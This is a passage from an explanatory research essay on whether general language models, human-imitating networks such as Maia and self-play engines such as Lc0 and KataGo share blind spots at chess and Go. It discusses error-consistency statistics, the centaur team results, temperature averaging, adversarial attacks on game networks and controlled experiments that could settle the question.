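Here *c*_obs is the observed rate of agreement and *c*_exp is the rate expected by chance. Suppose each player makes 50 errors in 1,000 positions. By chance they would share two or three errors and agree on 90.5% of positions. If they share 15, they agree on 93%, and κ is (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.26. A κ of 0 means the overlap is no greater than chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same positions.

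The formula also shows why the players must be equally strong. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that κ can't be high when two accuracies are very different. If one player is right on 95% of positions and another on 60%, they agree on at most 65%, which happens when the weaker player fails wherever the stronger one does. Chance alone gives 59% agreement, so κ can't exceed about 0.15. A low κ for Lc0 and a much weaker language model would therefore not show that they tend to fail on different positions.

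Finding that a language model and the self-play engine Lc0 make errors in the same positions would not prove that they share a blind spot, because some positions are hard for everybody. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) found that people blunder more often when more of the available moves are blunders. Two players with nothing else in common would both tend to fail in such positions. The overlap therefore needs a baseline, such as the overlap between Lc0 and a separately trained self-play network of the same strength. If the language model shares clearly fewer errors with Lc0 than that network does, its blind spots are probably different.

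### The closest studies so far

No published study appears to have run this test with a general language model. The closest comparison is *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024), which paired a Maia network that imitates human players rated 1900 with an Lc0 network of nearly equal strength. Both networks were chess-only, and neither searched ahead.

The two networks played as a team against a weak setting of Stockfish. When they agreed on a move, the team played it, and when they disagreed, a "manager" chose between their suggestions. These were the scores over 1,000 games, with a draw counting as half a point:

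| Player or team | Score |
|---|---|
| Lc0 network alone | 35.2% |
| Maia alone | 40.0% |
| Team, with a strong Stockfish choosing (best result) | 50.1% |
| Team, with a manager trained on the team's results | 54.4% |
| Team, with an "oracle" choosing | 79.9% |

The team did much better than either network alone, so the two evidently made some different mistakes, and the weaker Lc0 network must often have had the better move when they disagreed.

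The oracle's score overstates how different Maia and Lc0 are. The oracle played out both suggestions against a copy of the actual opponent and chose the one that led to the better result. That method could benefit from disagreements between almost any two players. All the teams that Shoresh and Loewenstein describe pair Maia with Lc0, so their results don't show whether two self-play networks, or two networks trained on human games, would have gained as much.

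*UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) compared gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, networks that imitate humans and Lc0 networks, partly on the same positions. But it scored each player by how often it predicted the human's move, not by whether its own move was good, and replaced the language model's illegal moves with random legal ones.

On Tang's puzzles, Stockfish at its weakest setting found the right move in about 79% of positions, and the network trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions found it in about 82%. Because these scores are close, comparing which positions each one missed would be a small version of the matched test, but the paper reports only the totals. Even then, neither player is a general language model or a self-play engine.

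### Opponents that adapt

Researchers found KataGo's worst weakness only by training an opponent to beat it. Tests of language models at chess almost never include such an opponent. On chessbenchllm, the Lichess-based leaderboard, the anchor programs play the same way no matter how often they have faced a model. The leaderboard's author predicts that people would exploit the models' weaknesses better than these programs do, which is plausible but untested.

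No one seems to have published an attempt to exploit a general language model at chess using an opponent, human or program, that learns from the model's mistakes.

The nearest evidence is Balogh and Jelasity's attack on chess-only networks, which relied on access to the network's probabilities. Playing strange moves was much less effective. An attacker that always played the legal move to which the network assigned the lowest probability forced an illegal reply in only about 6% of games against the model trained on Lichess games, less often than random moves did.

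How a network chooses its moves also affects the results. When the Lichess model sometimes played its second, third or fourth choice instead of always its first, the best attack's success rate rose from 39% to 65%. But with the same setting, the model also replied with an illegal move in 62% of games against an opponent that only played the model's own favourite moves. Much of the attack's apparent success therefore came from the model's own unreliability. Any test on a general language model would need the same comparison with an opponent that isn't trying to exploit the model.

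Copying the attack on KataGo against a reasoning model would be expensive, because the attacker queried KataGo's network many times for each move and every answer from a reasoning model is costly. Human opponents may be more practical, since a good player can form a theory about a model's weaknesses after a few games and test it in the next one. Crowded positions with many checks would be a sensible place to start, because GPT-5 often failed to answer checks on random boards. Under the leaderboard's rules, the human would also win if the model made two illegal attempts at the same move.

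## Does training on human games remove blind spots?

Comparing general language models with Lc0 can't show what human games contribute, because the two differ in too many other ways. Studies that vary the source of a player's chess knowledge while keeping more of the rest fixed provide better evidence. Most of these studies use networks trained to play only one game.

### How averaging removes some mistakes

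A network trained to imitate weak players can play better than any of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three transformers of 50 million parameters each on human games from Lichess, the first on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300, and the third up to 1500. The first two reached ratings of about 1500, but the third did not surpass the players it was trained on.

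The improvement depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a network favours its most likely output. If the network predicts move *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, then at temperature τ it plays that move with probability

*p*ᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/τ)

At a temperature of 1, the network plays each move with the probability it assigns to a human playing it. Near 0, it almost always plays the move it rates most probable. Zhang and colleagues prove that at temperature 1 a perfect copy of a group of players can't do better than the best of them, because its expected result is the average of theirs. At a low temperature, the network in effect takes a vote among the players on each move, and can therefore play better than any of them.

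The table shows how often the network plays the right move in three imaginary positions:

| Temperature | 60% of players find it | 40% find it, 60% fall into one trap | 40% find it, 60% scatter over six mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 31% | 73% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 1.7% | over 99.9% |

The figures for 60% assume that 25% of players make one mistake and 15% make another. In the other two positions, equally many players go wrong, but the network ends up nearly always right in one and nearly always wrong in the other, depending on whether the players make different mistakes or the same one.

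Averaging many players' moves cancels mistakes that differ from player to player but amplifies mistakes that most players share. In the position with the trap, 60% of the players go wrong, compared with 98% of the time for the network, even though its errors elsewhere have become rarer. If a whole class of positions contains such traps, averaging turns a common human weakness into a blind spot. This conclusion follows from the arithmetic; Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly their networks played but did not check which of the remaining mistakes were ones that most players share.

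They examined where the improvement came from, using 100 games between a low level of Stockfish and the network trained on the weakest players. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of the network's moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. Winning chances rose by about two percentage points per move on average, but by over five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they make a large blunder, and that they blunder in different ways.

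Zhang and colleagues think the network trained on players up to 1500 failed to improve because its data was less varied. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, moves varied less in the 1500 data than in the 1000 data. But most middlegame positions occur only once, so the measurement mainly covers openings and endgames. A network of this size may also be unable to play much better than 1500 from game records alone. Karvonen's chess-only network of the same size, also trained on moves alone, reached about 1300.

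The vote is only approximate, because these networks write each move one character at a time. Suppose 40% of players push a pawn to e5 and the other 60% split evenly between three knight moves. Most records then have "N" as the next character, so at a very low temperature the network plays a knight move, even though the pawn move was twice as popular as any single knight move.

### Networks built to copy people

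The Maia networks allow a rough check on this. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* describes nine of them, each trained on players in one rating band and best at predicting players near that band. Maia-1100, trained on players rated 1100 to 1200, is rated 1628 on the Lichess-based leaderboard. Maia-1900, trained on players rated 1900 to 2000, is rated 1816. Maia-1100 is therefore much stronger than the players it copies, while Maia-1900 is slightly weaker, which matches the pattern in *Transcendence*. The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because Lichess rates fast and slow games separately.

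In *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, Buffett (2026) reports that Maia-3 plays too strongly at low ratings, which is a nuisance for anyone who wants a human-like opponent. Buffett built a rival, Chessbook-1, and compared both with Allie 2.0, a much larger network for predicting human moves. The test used 28,000 positions from blitz games that people played on Lichess in September 2026, after the training data of all three networks ended.

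Allie 2.0 predicted the human's move 57.5% of the time, statistically tied with Maia-3 and Chessbook-1 at 57.3% each. Matching a person's strength doesn't make an engine play the same moves. Stockfish, limited to the player's rating, chose the human's move only 24% to 40% of the time.

Maia-3 predicted weak players' moves less accurately, getting 48.1% right for players rated 600 to 1000 and 62.6% for those above 2600. This would fit with weak players' mistakes being more scattered, though strong players may also be easier to predict because they more often find the one good move.

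Many mistakes are predictable, however, and averaging can't remove those. *Maia-2* (2024) reports that its network's advantage over the original Maia networks in predicting human moves was larger for blunders and other errors than for the best moves. If every blunder were a random slip, a better network would have little more to learn about them.

Shoresh and Loewenstein compared Maia's moves with Lc0's in positions where the two disagreed, looking for kinds of move that people tend to overlook or overuse. Most of the human biases they tested appeared in Maia's moves. For instance, Maia was less likely than Lc0 to make a flanking move, one that starts and ends within the three files at one edge of the board. But Maia showed no bias against backward moves, which people are supposed to find hard to see. The comparison did not check which moves were mistakes, so it shows differences in preference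 rather than in accuracy.

Training on human games also leaves gaps. Maia-3's training data leaves out every position after a player's clock first dropped below 30 seconds, so the model wasn't trained on how people play when they are almost out of time. Buffett found that its move predictions were weakest relative to Chessbook-1's in very fast games and in the last seconds on the clock.

### Go programs that started from human games

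AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, learned first from human games and then from self-play. It won four of the five games but lost the fourth after a series of bad replies to Lee's move 78, an unexpected play in the centre. Few people would have considered the move, so a network trained to predict human moves would probably have rated it unlikely, and the search would have spent little time on it.

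The game shows that initial training on human games doesn't prevent serious errors, but one game isn't enough to establish a blind spot. It also doesn't show which stage of training was responsible, because AlphaGo's later self-play could have caused the weakness or failed to correct it.

The cyclic attack on KataGo, which captures a large ring of its stones, is a better test because it targets a known class of positions. If the weakness comes from a lack of human games in training, programs that trained on human games should judge such rings correctly.

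FineArt, a Go program from the Chinese company Tencent, is the closest case. Synced (2017) described its main training method as a combination of human game records and self-play, like AlphaGo's. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) lists it among the programs with a similar blind spot, and Wang and colleagues report that other people have used the ring attack against it. This suggests that training on human games did not protect FineArt. But the attack came more than five years after Synced's description, and Tencent may have changed the training method by then.

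Training on human games would probably not remove this blind spot. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* notes that positions with rings rarely occur in human games. A network that learned from those games would therefore have trained on almost as few rings as KataGo did.

Human players have also had little practice with ring-shaped groups of stones, yet even amateurs usually see when one is in danger. They can count the empty points next to a group, whatever its shape. So people's advantage over the Go engine KataGo here probably comes from applying a general rule, and game records show only the moves that result from such rules.

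In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer instead attributed the misjudgement to convolutional networks, which pass information across the board step by step and might count the same empty points repeatedly around a ring. The developer added that this had not been proven. Two other self-play programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, made the same misjudgement when the developer tested them. In controlled changes to a position, KataGo's evaluation went badly wrong when one added connection closed the ring, but not after most other changes.

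A comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* combines this explanation with scarce data, arguing that a convolutional network learns a wrong method first and that rings are too rare in self-play to correct it. But the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained also misjudged rings, even on boards as small as 11 by 11, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, a page by the same research project, concludes that convolutional design is not the root cause. Scarce data remains a plausible explanation, but human games would not supply many of the missing examples of rings.

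KataGo's *Extra Networks* page offers a network from July 2024 trained only to predict human moves, using many games by players of all ranks and periods. Comparing its evaluations of positions with and without the connection that closes the ring would test the question directly, but no one appears to have published such a test.

### Human positions with engine answers

Human games give a network a range of positions and the moves people chose in them, and researchers can use one without the other.

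| Player | Source of the positions | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maia networks | human games | human moves |
| *Amortized Planning* networks | human games | Stockfish's evaluations |
| AlphaZero and Lc0 | self-play | the program's own search |

The networks in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* learn from Stockfish's scores. Stockfish scores a losing move as bad even if most people fall into the trap, so the networks don't learn the human mistake. Even without search, the largest network is far stronger than Maia-1900.

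Engine answers don't help a network with positions that the games never reach. The similar network that Mészáros and colleagues trained on Stockfish's moves followed the rules in unfamiliar Chess960 games but played worse. A network trained on Stockfish's answers also learns its mistakes, so if Stockfish misjudges a fortress, a perfect copy will too.

### Further training of a language model

General language models can also receive extra chess training. In ChessArena, Liu and colleagues started with Qwen3-8B, one of the weakest models they had tested. They first trained it on conversations about chess and then on selected answers from games between language models. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries moves and Stockfish's evaluation of each move determines the reward.

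These are the results of tests that did not supply a list of legal moves:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Moves that were legal | 9.8% | 87.6% |
| Moves among Stockfish's top three | 2.1% | 20.2% |
| Pieces named correctly on a given square | 36.0% | 79.0% |
| Legal moves among those listed for a piece | 14.1% | 52.6% |

The training fixed most of the illegal play, and the model now usually plays a legal move. But almost half of the moves it lists when asked about a given piece are illegal. Some of these questions are harder because they ask about an empty square or a piece of the side that isn't to move. Still, the model seems to have learned the rules less well than it has learned which moves to play.

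The model's move quality improved most when it could choose from a list. With the list, 40.2% of its moves were among Stockfish's top three, up from 13.4%, and its ChessArena rating rose from 1335 to 1776. Liu and colleagues suspect that it still relies partly on memorised patterns. It solved 10.5% of their puzzles, more than any non-reasoning model in the test, but Maia-1100 solved 74.6%.

Other attempts to train general language models for chess have also fallen well short of the engines. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, describe the results so far as only modest playing strength. Among their examples is a 2025 study by Hwang and colleagues, *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*

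### A language model with Lc0 inside

Bhaskar and colleagues, at Princeton University, took a different route. They connected a small general language model, SmolLM3-3B, to an Lc0 network. The result, called Queen, plays chess and explains its moves in English. The researchers built it in several steps:

1. The Lc0 network reads the position from a FEN. New connecting layers let the language model draw on the network's activations while it writes.
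2. The connecting layers learn to read the board by answering questions such as which pieces stand on a file, which moves give check, and what the board looks like after up to eight moves. During this step, the Lc0 network and the original parts of the language model stay unchanged.
3. The model learns to write explanations from about 8,400 examples by GPT-5.6 Sol, after a filter has removed those that recommend illegal or bad moves.
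4. The model suggests three moves for a position and analyses the position after each. Another language model combines the three analyses into one explanation. If Stockfish finds that this leads to better play than the original answer, it becomes training data.

The researchers repeated the last step seven times. Queen's rating rose from 1782 to 2697, on a scale tied to Lichess blitz ratings. In the same test, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2071, both at high reasoning effort. Small differences mean little because each player's rating comes from only 32 games, and Queen's rating fell by about 100 points in one round.

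Bhaskar and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what mattered. They did this before the seven rounds of improvement, because each round was expensive. "Safe first moves" are those that cost less than 10 percentage points of winning chances, on 1,000 tactical puzzles:

| Version, before the seven rounds | Rating | Safe first moves |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1782 | 73.9% |
| Text list of the pieces instead of Lc0 | 514 | 9.7% |
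| Lc0, but no training on board questions | 514 | 1.3% |

Lc0's reading of the board helped the language model a great deal, but only after the model had learned to use it. The fair comparison is between the ratings of 1782 and 514, because the version rated 2697 also had seven rounds of further training. Another model that lost all 32 of its games was also rated 514, so that rating is probably more the bottom of the scale than a measured strength.

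After training on board questions, the model correctly answered about 99% of questions about moves and captures in the current position, and 96% when it first had to work out the position after further moves. The finished Queen made a safe first move in 97.1% of ordinary positions, compared with 89.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Queen's explanations are less reliable than its moves, so it can play a good move for the wrong reasons. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave Queen 2.76 out of 5 for using chess concepts correctly and gave its own explanations 3.61. The judge may be biased towards its own style, but it also scored Gemini 3.1 Pro higher than Queen, at 3.30. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute Queen's low score to false claims about tactical patterns, which can pass from one round of training to the next.

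Nobody has tested whether Queen has Lc0's blind spots. All of Queen's rated games began with one of two very common openings. Bhaskar and colleagues compared Queen with the Lc0 network on 1,000 positions, each picked because it had at least five nearly equal moves, and found that the two chose different moves in 53.8% of them. Two players can easily choose different moves in such positions and still misjudge the same fortress.

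Queen is also weak evidence about the effect of training on human games. Many of its training positions came from them, but it was not trained to copy the moves people played. Its reading of the board came from a self-play network, and Stockfish filtered the answers.

### The case for fewer gaps

Self-play leaves gaps because certain positions rarely arise in it, and human games supply many positions that no single program would choose. Lichess alone recorded about a billion games in the ten months that Zhang and colleagues used. Missing data can be the whole problem. For example, AlphaZero solved nearly all the fortresses in one set after practising on them. In Go, KataGo's developer fixed its play in the very complicated Flying Dagger opening by adding a large collection of variations to its training, and Wang and colleagues note that other programs still play some of them badly. Averaging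 would then remove many of the careless mistakes that come with human games. A general language model can also be trained on books that explain fortresses.

However, the training that fixed these engines used positions chosen to target a known weakness. Ordinary human games help only with the weaknesses they cover, and they rarely include rings of stones in Go or blocked chess positions like Penrose's.

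Records of human games also leave out much of what good players can foresee. A ladder in Go is a long chase across the board, often the first tactic a beginner learns. Wang and colleagues report that Go programs struggle to predict early whether the chased stones will escape, and that KataGo needed a hand-written routine for this. People usually stop playing a ladder once they see how it will end, so their games probably contain few complete ones. Chess players likewise resign lost games long before checkmate.

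Training on human games probably removes some gaps, such as unfamiliar openings and styles of play. But no published test appears to show that a network trained on human games handles fortresses, or any other known blind spot of self-play engines, better than those engines do.

### The case for different gaps

Training on human games and training by self-play should leave different weaknesses. A network that imitates people keeps the mistakes that most people share, even in common positions. A self-play engine quickly loses those mistakes because its opponent punishes them, but it keeps the ones that neither side exposes. Results from teaming Maia with Lc0 support this, since the two networks were nearly equal in strength and scored much better together than either did alone. Maia also has several recognisably human habits that Lc0 lacks.

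This is the most plausible of the three views, but most of the evidence concerns moves in general, while a blind spot covers a whole class of positions. A team of two self-play networks might have gained as much. Stockfish's low agreement with people of the same rating is even weaker evidence, because an engine playing below full strength makes artificial mistakes.

Human games and self-play must also leave some of the same blind spots. If FineArt still relied on human games when people attacked it, it shared its worst known weakness with programs trained without them. Rings of stones are rare in both kinds of training, so neither corrects the error. Blind spots are more likely to differ where one kind of training has many examples and the other has few.

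### The case that the comparison cannot tell

Chess makes up a tiny part of a general language model's training data, perhaps 1% or less even for OpenAI's older models. Such a model may play badly because it was trained on too little chess, because it misreads the board, or because it answers without enough reasoning. None of these has much to do with whether the games came from people. Queen's results strongly support this objection. Replacing a text description of the board with Lc0's representation raised the share of safe first moves from 9.7% to 73.9%, with the same language model and the same example explanations. Qwen3-8B's rate of legal moves rose almost ninefold with further training. If changes like these can alter a model's errors this much, a difference between GPT-6 Astra and Lc0 is very weak evidence about the effect of training on human games.

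Comparing a general language model with an engine can't isolate the effect of training on human games, because even a model and an engine of equal strength would differ in other ways. Researchers could already test that effect by giving the same fortresses to Maia-3, which learned from human games, and to Lc0 networks that share its basic design but learned from self-play.

A cleaner experiment would train three copies of one chess network:

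- one on positions from human games, with the moves that people played;
- one on the same positions, with Stockfish's evaluations;
- one on the same number of positions from self-play games, also with Stockfish's evaluations.

If the two networks that learned from human positions fail on different classes of positions, the human moves caused the difference, whereas a difference between the two that learned from Stockfish comes from the choice of positions. The experiment would need repeated training runs, because two copies trained on identical data also differ somewhat by chance. It would not show what a general language model gains from reading explanations of chess, the one source of knowledge that both Maia and Lc0 lack.
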